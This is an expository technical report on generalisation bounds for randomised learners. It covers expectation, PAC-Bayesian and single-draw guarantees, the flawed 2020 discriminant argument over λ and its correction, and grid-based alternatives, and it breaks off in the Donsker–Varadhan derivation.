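# High-probability bounds on the test loss of randomised learning algorithms

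## Training loss, test loss and three kinds of guarantee

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples, the training set, and returns a hypothesis, such as a classifier or the weights of a neural network. It is easy to measure how well the hypothesis does on the training examples, but its users care about how well it will do on new ones. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the difference between the two. Many learning algorithms also make random choices. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, starts from random weights and visits the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. A bound for such an algorithm must account for both the random draw of the data and the algorithm's own randomness.

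Two research traditions developed around this problem, largely in parallel, as Hellström, Durisi and colleagues recount in *Generalization Bounds* (2023). PAC-Bayesian theory began with John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and David McAllester in 1998. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion of learnability that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984.) The information-theoretic tradition in its present form dates from work by Daniel Russo and James Zou in 2016 and by Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky in 2017. It treats the learner as a noisy channel from data to hypothesis and measures how much information passes through. The two traditions share most of their tools, but their results have tended to be different kinds of statement.

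### The learner and its losses

The training set $Z=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from an unknown data distribution $\mu$. A randomised learning algorithm $P(W|Z)$ maps each training set to a probability distribution over hypotheses $W$. This distribution is called the posterior, even when it doesn't come from Bayes' rule. A deterministic algorithm is the special case where the posterior puts all its weight on one hypothesis.

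A loss function $\ell(w,z)$ scores hypothesis $w$ on example $z$. For classifiers the standard choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss and the population loss are

$$\hat L(w,Z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,Z_i),\qquad L(w)=\mathbb{E}_{Z'\sim\mu}[\ell(w,Z')],$$

and the generalisation gap is $\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)=L(w)-\hat L(w,Z)$. Nobody can compute $L(w)$, since $\mu$ is unknown. The test loss, the average loss on a finite set of examples kept out of training, estimates it.

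The estimate is a good one. For a fixed hypothesis and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result on averages of bounded random variables) gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ test examples,

$$L(w)\le \text{test loss}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 test examples and $\delta=0.05$, the added term is about 0.012. The same inequality does not apply to the training loss. As Alquier (2021) explains in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, it holds for a hypothesis fixed before the data arrive, but the learner chose this one using the data, very likely because its loss on them was low. A held-out test set avoids the problem, but its examples cannot be used for training. Generalisation bounds instead use the training loss and measure how strongly the choice of hypothesis depended on the data.

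### What the average runs over, and what the probability runs over

For a randomised learner, "the gap is at most $\varepsilon$" can mean at least three things. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (Hellström and Durisi, 2020) presents the three together.

An **expectation bound** averages over everything, the training set and the learner's randomness together:

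$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{W,Z}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

The statement contains no probability. It describes the algorithm's average behaviour over many training sets, so large positive gaps on some can cancel against negative gaps on others.

A **PAC-Bayesian bound** holds the training set fixed and averages over the posterior only. The probability is over the training set:

$$\Pr_{Z}\Bigl(\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\varepsilon\Bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

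This fits a system that draws a fresh hypothesis from the posterior for every prediction.

A **single-draw bound** averages over nothing. The probability is over the training set and the drawn hypothesis jointly:

$$\Pr_{Z,W}\bigl(|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

This situation arises when someone trains one network, once, and deploys it. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should get one reproducible answer rather than a new random draw at each visit. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, say that classical PAC-Bayesian bounds are unusable in many practical situations because they require random predictions at test time.

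In *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022) rank expectation bounds as the easiest to prove and single-draw bounds as the hardest. Expectation bounds are easier in large part because the absolute value is taken after averaging, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. They cannot cancel in $\mathbb{E}|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|$, where the absolute value is inside the average. Harutyunyan et al. construct a learner whose expected gap is zero although its gap is at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2.

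Most PAC-Bayesian bounds hold for all posteriors at once, with an $\varepsilon$ that depends on the posterior, although the formula above does not show this. A practitioner can therefore look at the data, search for the posterior with the best bound, and still rely on that bound. A single-draw bound applies to one rule $P(W|Z)$, fixed in advance, because its probability is computed under that rule.

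The names for these bounds vary. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) calls expectation bounds "MAC-Bayesian", for "mean approximately correct". Single-draw bounds are also called "pointwise", "de-randomised" and, most often in recent papers, "disintegrated" PAC-Bayes bounds. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) credits the first of them to 2007 work by Olivier Catoni and by Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret. "De-randomised" is ambiguous because some authors use it for bounds on the average hypothesis, for example a network with the posterior's mean weights. The rest of this report uses the terms "expectation", "PAC-Bayesian" and "single-draw".

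### A learner that occasionally memorises

A small example shows how much the three guarantees can differ. Let the inputs be uniform over $N=10^{12}$ points, and let every label be a fresh fair coin flip, 0 or 1, whatever the input. Every hypothesis then has population loss exactly 1/2. The learner receives $n=10{,}000$ examples. Usually it returns a fixed rule, "always answer 0". With probability $q$ it instead memorises the examples, returning the function that repeats the stored label on each training input and answers 0 everywhere else.

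The chance that any input occurs twice in the training set is below $n^2/(2N)=0.00005$, small enough to ignore. So the memorised function has training loss 0 and a gap of 1/2. The fixed rule is wrong on the examples with label 1, about half of all examples. Its gap, $\xi$, has mean zero and standard deviation $1/(2\sqrt n)=0.005$.

Suppose first that an internal coin, independent of the data, decides whether to memorise. Then:

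- The expected gap is $q\cdot\frac12+(1-q)\cdot 0=q/2$.
- The posterior-averaged gap is $q/2+(1-q)\,\xi$, which is close to $q/2$ on practically every dataset.
- The gap of the drawn hypothesis is 1/2 with probability $q$, and $\xi$ otherwise.

We can also replace the coin with a function of the dataset. We mark a fraction $q$ of the input points in advance, and the learner memorises exactly when its first training input is marked. The marks are independent of the labels, so the expected gap is still $q/2$, and the gap of the returned hypothesis is still 1/2 with probability $q$. But the learner is now deterministic, so its posterior puts all its mass on one hypothesis, and averaging over it doesn't change the gap. The posterior-averaged gap is therefore 1/2 on a fraction $q$ of datasets and $\xi$ on the others.

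The table below gives the values for $q=0.05$. In rows with a $\delta$, the entry is the smallest constant $\varepsilon$ for which the guarantee holds.

| Guarantee | Internal coin | Function of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| PAC-Bayesian, δ = 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.5 |
| Single-draw, δ = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PAC-Bayesian, δ = 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Single-draw, δ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

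The columns differ only in the PAC-Bayesian rows. A single-draw guarantee combines the randomness of the dataset and of the draw into one $\delta$, so a 5% failure rate may mean that 5% of the draws fail on every dataset or that every draw fails on 5% of the datasets. The expected gap is 0.025 in both cases, which does not show that the gap is sometimes 1/2.

The rows for $\delta=0.1$ show that the three guarantees do not always run from weak to strong. Once $\delta$ exceeds $q$, the allowed failures can include all the memorising runs, so the true single-draw figure drops below the expected gap. How a bound changes as $\delta$ shrinks matters as much as its value at any one $\delta$.

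*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) gives an example similar to the dataset-driven version. Its deterministic learner never errs on its $n$ training examples, but with probability between $1/n$ and $4/n$ it returns a hypothesis with population loss of at least 1/2. The learner checks whether the whole sample falls inside one of a large family of pre-chosen sets, each covering at most half the domain. If so, it returns a function that is right on that set and wrong outside it.

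### Uniform bounds

An older kind of guarantee does without a learner altogether. A uniform-convergence bound holds for every hypothesis in a class $\mathcal W$ at once:

$$\Pr_Z\bigl(|\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } w\in\mathcal W\bigr)\ge 1-\delta .$$

For a class of $M$ hypotheses and a loss between 0 and 1, adding the failure probabilities of the $M$ separate Hoeffding bounds gives a one-sided version with $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)/(2n)}$. For infinite classes of binary classifiers, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ replaces $\log M$, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

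A small uniform bound is enough on its own, because the PAC-Bayesian and single-draw guarantees follow from it with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for any learner. But the worst hypothesis in the class determines the bound's value. In the memoriser example, the class has to contain every function that memorisation might produce, so on practically every dataset some member has training loss 0 and population loss 1/2. No uniform bound below 1/2 can be true for that class, even for a learner with $q=0$ that always returns the fixed rule. Large neural networks are in a similar position. Hellström and colleagues note that some data distributions and some weight settings generalise badly, while natural data and ordinary training do well. Guarantees that depend on $P(W|Z)$ can take advantage of this difference.

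### Measuring the dependence on the data

These bounds require a measure of how much the hypothesis depends on the training set. The measure is built from quantities in information theory. All logarithms are natural.

**Relative entropy**, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

$$D(P\|Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Bigl[\log\frac{dP}{dQ}\Bigr],$$

where $dP/dQ$ is the ratio of their probabilities or densities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $P=Q$. For example, if $Q$ is uniform over $M$ hypotheses and $P$ puts everything on one of them, $D(P\|Q)=\log M$, the same term as in the bound for finite classes.

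**Absolute continuity**, written $P\ll Q$, means that every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. Without it, the ratio $dP/dQ$ is undefined and the relative entropy is defined to be infinite. For example, suppose $Q$ is a Gaussian prior, meaning a Gaussian reference distribution over weights. Any single weight vector has probability zero under $Q$, so a learner that outputs real-valued weights without noise has infinite relative entropy with respect to $Q$.

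**Information density** measures dependence at one particular pair of hypothesis and dataset:

$$\imath(w,z)=\log\frac{dP_{WZ}}{d(P_W P_Z)}(w,z),$$

where $P_{WZ}$ is the joint distribution and $P_W$ and $P_Z$ are the two marginals. With finitely many hypotheses it equals $\log\bigl(P(w|z)/P_W(w)\bigr)$. If the learner returns $w$ with probability 1/2 on this dataset but only 1/8 averaged over datasets, the information density is $\log 4$; with the two probabilities exchanged it is $-\log 4$.

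**Mutual information** is the mean of $\imath(W,Z)$, $I(W;Z)=\mathbb{E}[\imath(W,Z)]=D(P_{WZ}\|P_WP_Z)$. It is zero for a learner that ignores its data, and $\log k$ for a deterministic learner that returns each of $k$ hypotheses with equal probability.

The bounds also need some control on how wildly the loss can vary. A loss is **$\sigma$-sub-Gaussian** if, for every hypothesis $w$ and every real $\lambda$,

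$$\mathbb{E}_{Z'\sim\mu}\bigl[e^{\lambda(L(w)-\ell(w,Z'))}\bigr]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2},$$

meaning that its fluctuations are no heavier-tailed than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any loss with values in $[0,1]$ qualifies with $\sigma=1/2$, and averaging over $n$ independent examples shrinks $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

### Confidence and data dependence

"High-probability" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. Hellström and Durisi reserve it for bounds that grow at most like $\log(1/\delta)$ as the failure probability $\delta$ shrinks, so a bound that holds with probability 0.99 need not qualify. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises $\log(1/\delta)$ from 3.0 to 7.6. If that term dominates a bound of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, keeping the bound at its old value takes about two and a half times as many examples. If the bound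 has $1/\delta$ in place of the logarithm, it takes a hundred times as many. The single-draw bound that Bassily and colleagues derive from mutual information depends on $1/\delta$ in this way.

Bounds can also be data-dependent or data-independent. $D(P(W|Z)\,\|\,P_W)$ changes with the training set, and $\imath(W,Z)$ changes with both the training set and the drawn hypothesis, so bounds built on them are data-dependent and can be small for one dataset and large for another. $I(W;Z)$ is fixed for a given learner and data distribution, so bounds built on it are data-independent. Data-independent bounds can be used to plan how many examples will be enough. Data-dependent bounds are often tighter, and many of the data-independent bounds in the literature are relaxations of them.

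Data-dependent does not yet mean computable, though. The marginal $P_W$ averages the learner's output over all the training sets that $\mu$ might have produced, and $\mu$ is unknown. To get a number, one replaces $P_W$ with a prior $Q$ that can be written down without the training data. On average over training sets the price of the replacement is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\bigl[D(P(W|Z)\,\|\,Q)\bigr]=I(W;Z)+D(P_W\|Q).$$

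## How one exponential inequality yields all three bounds

The expectation, PAC-Bayesian and single-draw bounds all follow from one inequality about an exponential average. Zhang (2006), in *Information-theoretic upper and lower bounds for statistical estimation*, named it the "information exponential inequality" and used it to analyse randomised estimators. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, used the same kind of inequality for the 0–1 loss. In 2020 Hellström and Durisi extended Catoni's approach to sub-Gaussian losses and derived all three kinds of bound from it. Their proof mishandled one free parameter, which must be treated differently in bounds in probability than in bounds in expectation.

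The method rests on a simple fact. Suppose a random variable $U$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[e^U]\le 1$. Then two things follow:

- Jensen's inequality gives $e^{\mathbb{E}[U]}\le\mathbb{E}[e^U]\le 1$, so $\mathbb{E}[U]\le 0$.
- Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$) gives $U\le\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

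So a single statement about $e^U$ bounds both the mean and the tail of $U$. We still need to find a suitable $U$ that contains the generalisation gap. *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (2023) develops a notation for such statements that combines Zhang's expectation and probability bounds in a single line.

### Building the inequality

**Fix a hypothesis.** Take a hypothesis $w$ chosen without the data, and a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian loss. The gap $\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)$ is then $\sigma/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian, so for every real number $\lambda$,

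$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}\Bigr)\Bigr]\le 1 .$$

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how heavily the average weighs datasets with a large gap. Nothing in the problem dictates its value.

**Average over a prior.** The inequality holds for each $w$ separately, so it also holds on average over hypotheses drawn from a prior $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}\Bigr)\Bigr]\le 1 .$$

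This step swaps the order of the two averages, which is valid because $Q$ doesn't depend on $Z$. So far the hypothesis and the data are independent, and no learning has taken place.

**Change the measure.** The learner draws $W$ from $P(W|Z)$, not from $Q$. With finitely many hypotheses, any non-negative function $h$ satisfies

$$\sum_w Q(w)\,h(w)\;\ge\sum_{w:\,P(w|Z)>0}P(w|Z)\,\frac{Q(w)}{P(w|Z)}\,h(w)=\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}\Bigl[h(W)\,e^{-\imath_Q(W,Z)}\Bigr],$$

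where $\imath_Q(w,z)=\log\bigl(P(w|z)/Q(w)\bigr)$. The left side can be larger because the right side leaves out hypotheses that the learner never returns on this dataset. For continuous hypotheses, densities replace the probabilities. Putting the exponential from the previous step in place of $h$ gives the exponential inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{W,Z}\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\lambda\,\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)-\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}-\imath_Q(W,Z)\Bigr)\Bigr]\le 1 .$$

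The average is now over the true joint distribution of the data and the learned hypothesis. If $Q$ is the marginal $P_W$, then $\imath_Q$ is the information density $\imath$.

The subtracted term compensates for the learner having seen the data. For instance, where the term is $\log 4$, it multiplies the exponential by 1/4. If the learner ignores its data, $\imath=0$ everywhere, so the inequality reduces to the one for independent hypotheses.

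Zhang's original version makes no assumption about the tails of the loss. As Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, present it, it puts a surrogate in place of the population loss:

$$M_\beta(w)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{Z'\sim\mu}\bigl[e^{-\beta\ell(w,Z')}\bigr],\qquad \beta=\lambda/n .$$

With this choice, the exponential $\exp\bigl(n\beta(M_\beta(w)-\hat L(w,Z))\bigr)$ has mean exactly 1 for each fixed $w$, because the data are independent and the factors cancel. An assumption on the loss is needed only at the end, to turn a bound on $M_\beta$ into a bound on $L$. For a $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian loss, $L(w)\le M_\beta(w)+\beta\sigma^2/2$, which gives the same result as before. Other tail assumptions give a different correction in place of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

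### Three ways out of the exponential

For the **expectation bound**, apply Jensen's inequality to the whole average, over data and hypothesis together. With $Q=P_W$ the mean of $\imath$ is the mutual information, so

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}+I(W;Z)\qquad\text{for every real }\lambda .$$

Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ and minimising the right side, at $\lambda=\sqrt{2nI(W;Z)}/\sigma$, bounds the expected gap from above. Negative values of $\lambda$ bound it from below. Together they give

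$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,I(W;Z)},$$

the bound that Xu and Raginsky published in 2017.

For the **PAC-Bayesian bound**, apply Jensen's inequality only to the average over $W$, with the training set held fixed. This replaces the gap by its posterior average and $\imath_Q$ by the relative entropy $D(P(W|Z)\|Q)$, and an exponential average over $Z$ remains. Markov's inequality then gives, for a fixed $\lambda>0$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

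$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{D(P(W|Z)\|Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

Alquier proves a stronger version by taking the worst case over posteriors before applying Markov's inequality, so the bound holds for all posteriors at once.

For the **single-draw bound**, skip Jensen's inequality and apply Markov's directly. For a fixed $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the drawn hypothesis together,

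$$\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)\le\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac{\imath_Q(W,Z)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

Each use of Jensen's inequality replaces a random quantity with its average, and Markov's inequality adds the confidence term $\log(1/\delta)$. This term is logarithmic because Markov's inequality is applied to a quantity with the gap in its exponent. Applying it to the absolute gap itself would give a factor of $1/\delta$.

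The same steps work with a different comparison of the training and population losses in the exponent, and a better choice can give bounds of order $1/n$.

### Why λ is free in expectation but not in probability

The three derivations are similar, but only the expectation bound above is free of $\lambda$. Before minimisation, that bound relates fixed numbers (the expected gap, the mutual information, $\sigma$ and $n$) and holds for every $\lambda$ with no failure probability. It therefore holds for all $\lambda$ simultaneously, and we can choose the one that gives the tightest bound.

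For each value of $\lambda$, the PAC-Bayesian inequality fails on a set of datasets with probability at most $\delta$. These sets can differ between values of $\lambda$, so the probability that a dataset falls in at least one of them may be much greater than $\delta$. Similarly, a 20-sided die has a 95% chance of not landing on a face named before the roll, but someone who names the face after the roll can always name the one it landed on.

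Choosing the best $\lambda$ amounts to naming the face after the roll. The value that minimises the PAC-Bayesian bound is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{2n\Bigl(D(P(W|Z)\|Q)+\log\frac1\delta\Bigr)},$$

which depends on the training set through the relative entropy. In the single-draw case it depends on the drawn hypothesis as well. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) rules out tuning $\lambda$ by gradient descent for this reason: the tuned value would be a random variable, and the theorem covers only constants.

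One can guess $\lambda$ beforehand, but a poor guess can make the bound much looser. For example, with $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and a loss between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma=1/2$, someone who expects a relative entropy of 100 would choose $\lambda\approx 2{,}870$. If the relative entropy is 100, the bound on the gap is 0.072. If it is 1,000, the bound is 0.385, compared with 0.224 for the ideal $\lambda$. If it is 0, the bound is 0.037, compared with 0.012.

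### The error of 2020

Hellström and Durisi wanted bounds without $\lambda$. In their proof of the PAC-Bayesian bound they arrived at the statement that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]+D(P(W|Z)\|P_W)+\log\frac1\delta\ge 0 .$$

They read the left side as a parabola in $\lambda$ that never goes below zero. Such a parabola has a discriminant of at most zero, and from this they obtained

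$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(D(P(W|Z)\|P_W)+\log\frac1\delta\Bigr)} .$$

They had used the same discriminant argument for the expectation bound, where it is valid. It is invalid here because the probability statement holds for one fixed $\lambda$, and a parabola that is non-negative at one point can be negative elsewhere. The same flaw affected their single-draw bound, which has $\imath(W,Z)$ in place of the relative entropy, and the two corresponding bounds for the random-subset setting.

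Banerjee and Montúfar pointed out that the proof optimises the parameter without the correction this requires. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) reports the same mistake in a 2021 paper by Guedj and Pujol on sub-Gaussian losses.

### The correction

Hellström and Durisi, in *Corrections to “Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density”*, eliminate $\lambda$ before seeing the data and put the square of the gap in the exponent.

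Choosing the best $\lambda$ at the start, inside the average for a fixed hypothesis, can make that average infinite. The largest value of $\lambda g-\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2n)$ over all $\lambda$ is $ng^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $g$ stands for $\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)$. The mean of $\exp\bigl(ng^2/(2\sigma^2)\bigr)$ is infinite when, for example, $g$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Markov's inequality then gives no bound.

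A slightly smaller exponent has a finite mean. To show this, draw $\lambda$ at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a variance fixed beforehand, instead of maximising over it. The inequality $\mathbb{E}_Z[\exp(\lambda g-\lambda^2\sigma^2/(2n))]\le1$ holds for every $\lambda$, so it holds on average over this draw. With variance $cn/\bigl((1-c)\sigma^2\bigr)$, for some $c$ between 0 and 1, the Gaussian integral works out to

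$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\frac{c\,n}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)^2\Bigr)\Bigr]\le\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c}} .$$

Averaging over a parameter in this way is known as the method of mixtures. Hellström and Durisi take the inequality from a textbook and set $c=1-1/n$, which makes the right side $\sqrt n$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\frac{n-1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)^2\Bigr)\Bigr]\le\sqrt n .$$

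From here the argument runs as before. Averaging over $P_W$ and changing the measure gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{W,Z}\Bigl[\exp\Bigl(\frac{n-1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)^2-\log\sqrt n-\imath(W,Z)\Bigr)\Bigr]\le 1 .$$

For the PAC-Bayesian bound, Jensen's inequality comes in twice: once to move the posterior average into the exponent, and once because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set,

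$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n-1}\Bigl(D(P(W|Z)\|P_W)+\log\frac{\sqrt n}{\delta}\Bigr)} .$$

Markov's inequality alone gives the single-draw bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set and the draw:

$$|\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n-1}\Bigl(\imath(W,Z)+\log\frac{\sqrt n}{\delta}\Bigr)} .$$

Neither bound contains $\lambda$, and both hold for positive and negative gaps. A prior $Q$ can again replace $P_W$. The correction also requires absolute continuity in both directions.

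The bounds have $n-1$ where the 2020 formulas have $n$, and $\log(\sqrt n/\delta)$ where those have $\log(1/\delta)$. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, changing $n$ to $n-1$ raises the bound by only 0.005%. The logarithm grows from 3.0 to 7.6, which matters if the relative entropy is small. With $\sigma=1/2$, the bound rises from 0.0122 to 0.0195 (59%) when the relative entropy is 0, and from 0.0718 to 0.0734 (about 2%) when it is 100.

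The $\sqrt n$ comes from the choice of $c$, and other choices avoid it. With $c=0.9$, for example, the PAC-Bayesian bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{0.9\,n}\Bigl(D(P(W|Z)\|P_W)+\log\frac1\delta+1.15\Bigr)} .$$

This choice of $c$ adds a constant term and has the same effect as discarding a tenth of the examples. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, it gives a smaller bound than $c=1-1/n$ as long as the relative entropy is below about 27. Above that, $c=1-1/n$ is better. As with $\lambda$, we must choose $c$ before seeing the data.

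### Why the data-independent bounds survive

The 2020 paper also contained bounds in probability whose right-hand side is a fixed number. Hellström and Durisi state that these bounds hold as printed, although the steps in their proofs need to be reordered.

The simplest example bounds the posterior-averaged gap through mutual information. The mean of $D(P(W|Z)\|P_W)$ over training sets is $I(W;Z)$, so by Markov's inequality this relative entropy is at most $2I(W;Z)/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. Insert this into the PAC-Bayesian inequality for a fixed $\lambda$, itself taken with failure probability $\delta/2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

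$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2n}+\frac1\lambda\Bigl(\frac{2I(W;Z)}{\delta}+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr).$$

No quantity on the right depends on the training set any more, so the best $\lambda$ is a constant. Substituting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P(W|Z)}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Bigl(\frac{2I(W;Z)}{\delta}+\log\frac2\delta\Bigr)},$$

with $n$ rather than $n-1$ and without $\sqrt n$. It makes no difference that nobody knows $I(W;Z)$ in practice. The proof needs $\lambda$ to be the same for every training set, and doesn't need anyone to know its value. The bounds in terms of higher moments, Rényi divergence and maximal leakage (two other measures of dependence) survive for the same reason.

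Hellström and Durisi state this bound for the absolute value of the gap, which requires both $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$. Counting the failure events separately then gives three instead of two, so a strict version of this proof has 3 in place of each 2 inside the parentheses.

### A grid of λ values

The older remedy keeps $\lambda$ but restricts it to a list of $L$ values fixed before seeing the data. The PAC-Bayesian inequality is applied to each value with failure probability $\delta/L$. By the union bound, the probability that any of these $L$ inequalities fails is at most $\delta$. One may therefore choose the value that gives the smallest bound after seeing the data, but $\log(L/\delta)$ replaces $\log(1/\delta)$ in the bound.

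Alquier compares two lists of values for $\lambda$. The whole numbers from 1 to $n$ add $\log n$, which is 9.2 for $n=10{,}000$. Only ten powers of $e$ lie in that range, and they add 2.3. They are more widely spaced, so the best $\lambda$ may fall between two of them. If the chosen $\lambda$ differs from the best one by a factor $r$, the bound grows by a factor $(r+1/r)/2$. Some power of $e$ is within a factor $\sqrt e$ of any $\lambda$ in the range, so the bound grows by at most 13%.

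A list fitted to the problem can be even shorter. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\lambda^*$ is never below $\sqrt{8n\log(1/\delta)}$, and when it exceeds $4n$ the bound is above 1 and therefore useless. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the useful range runs from about 490 to 40,000. Seven values cover it, starting at 700 and doubling each time. They add $\log 7\approx1.9$, and the spacing increases the bound by at most another 6%. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that, in general, a list with ratio $r$ between neighbours needs about $\log(b/a)/\log r$ values to cover an interval from $a$ to $b$. The technique is standard enough that the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes a version of it as an exercise.

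Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues object that a grid must be redesigned for each problem, which requires an explicit formula for the best $\lambda$ that may not exist for losses with heavier tails. Instead, they group the possible datasets by their relative entropy, rounded up to a whole number $k$. Within each group, one fixed $\lambda$ is close to the best. There are $n$ groups with $k$ from 1 to $n$, and each gets a failure probability of $\delta/n$. Datasets with a relative entropy above $n$ get no useful bound, but they wouldn't have had one anyway. The result has $\log(en/\delta)$ in place of $\log(1/\delta)$, where the factor $e$ accounts for the rounding. They also give a version that covers every value of the relative entropy and has no $n$ in the logarithm. It multiplies the relative entropy by 1.1 and adds about 5.6 to $\log(1/\delta)$.

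The table compares the upper bounds on the posterior-averaged gap for a loss between 0 and 1, with $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Each column uses one value of the relative entropy $D$. The grid row includes the full 6% by which the grid spacing can loosen the bound.

| Method | D = 0 | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 formula (proof invalid) | 0.0122 | 0.0255 | 0.0718 | 0.2239 |
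| Squared gap, c = 1 − 1/n (published correction) | 0.0195 | 0.0297 | 0.0734 | 0.2245 |
| Squared gap, c = 0.9 | 0.0152 | 0.0280 | 0.0761 | 0.2362 |
| Grid of seven λ values | 0.0167 | 0.0290 | 0.0768 | 0.2378 |
| Rounding D, with log(en/δ) | 0.0257 | 0.0341 | 0.0752 | 0.2251 |

The published correction adds very little to the bound when the relative entropy is in the hundreds or more. For a posterior that stays very close to its prior, a short grid or a smaller $c$ gives a tighter bound. The grid and the rounding method bound the gap only from above, which is what a guarantee on the population loss requires.

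## PAC-Bayesian bounds and the average over the posterior

The derivation using the information density bounds the posterior-averaged gap for a single rule $P(W|Z)$, fixed before the data are seen. A formula of Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan gives a bound that holds for all posteriors at once, including those chosen after seeing the data.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Let $Q$ be a prior and $h$ a bounded function of the hypothesis. Then

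$$\log\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\bigl[e^{h(W)}\bigr]=\sup_{P}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}[h(W)]-D(P\|Q)\Bigr\},$$

where the supremum runs over all distributions $P$ over hypotheses.

The proof is short. Let $Q_h$ be the prior reweighted by $e^h$, so that its density relative to $Q$ is $e^{h}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^h]$. Writing out the definition of relative entropy gives

$$D(P\|Q_h)=D(P\|Q)-\mathbb{E}_{P}[h]+\log\mathbb{E}_{Q}[e^{h}].$$

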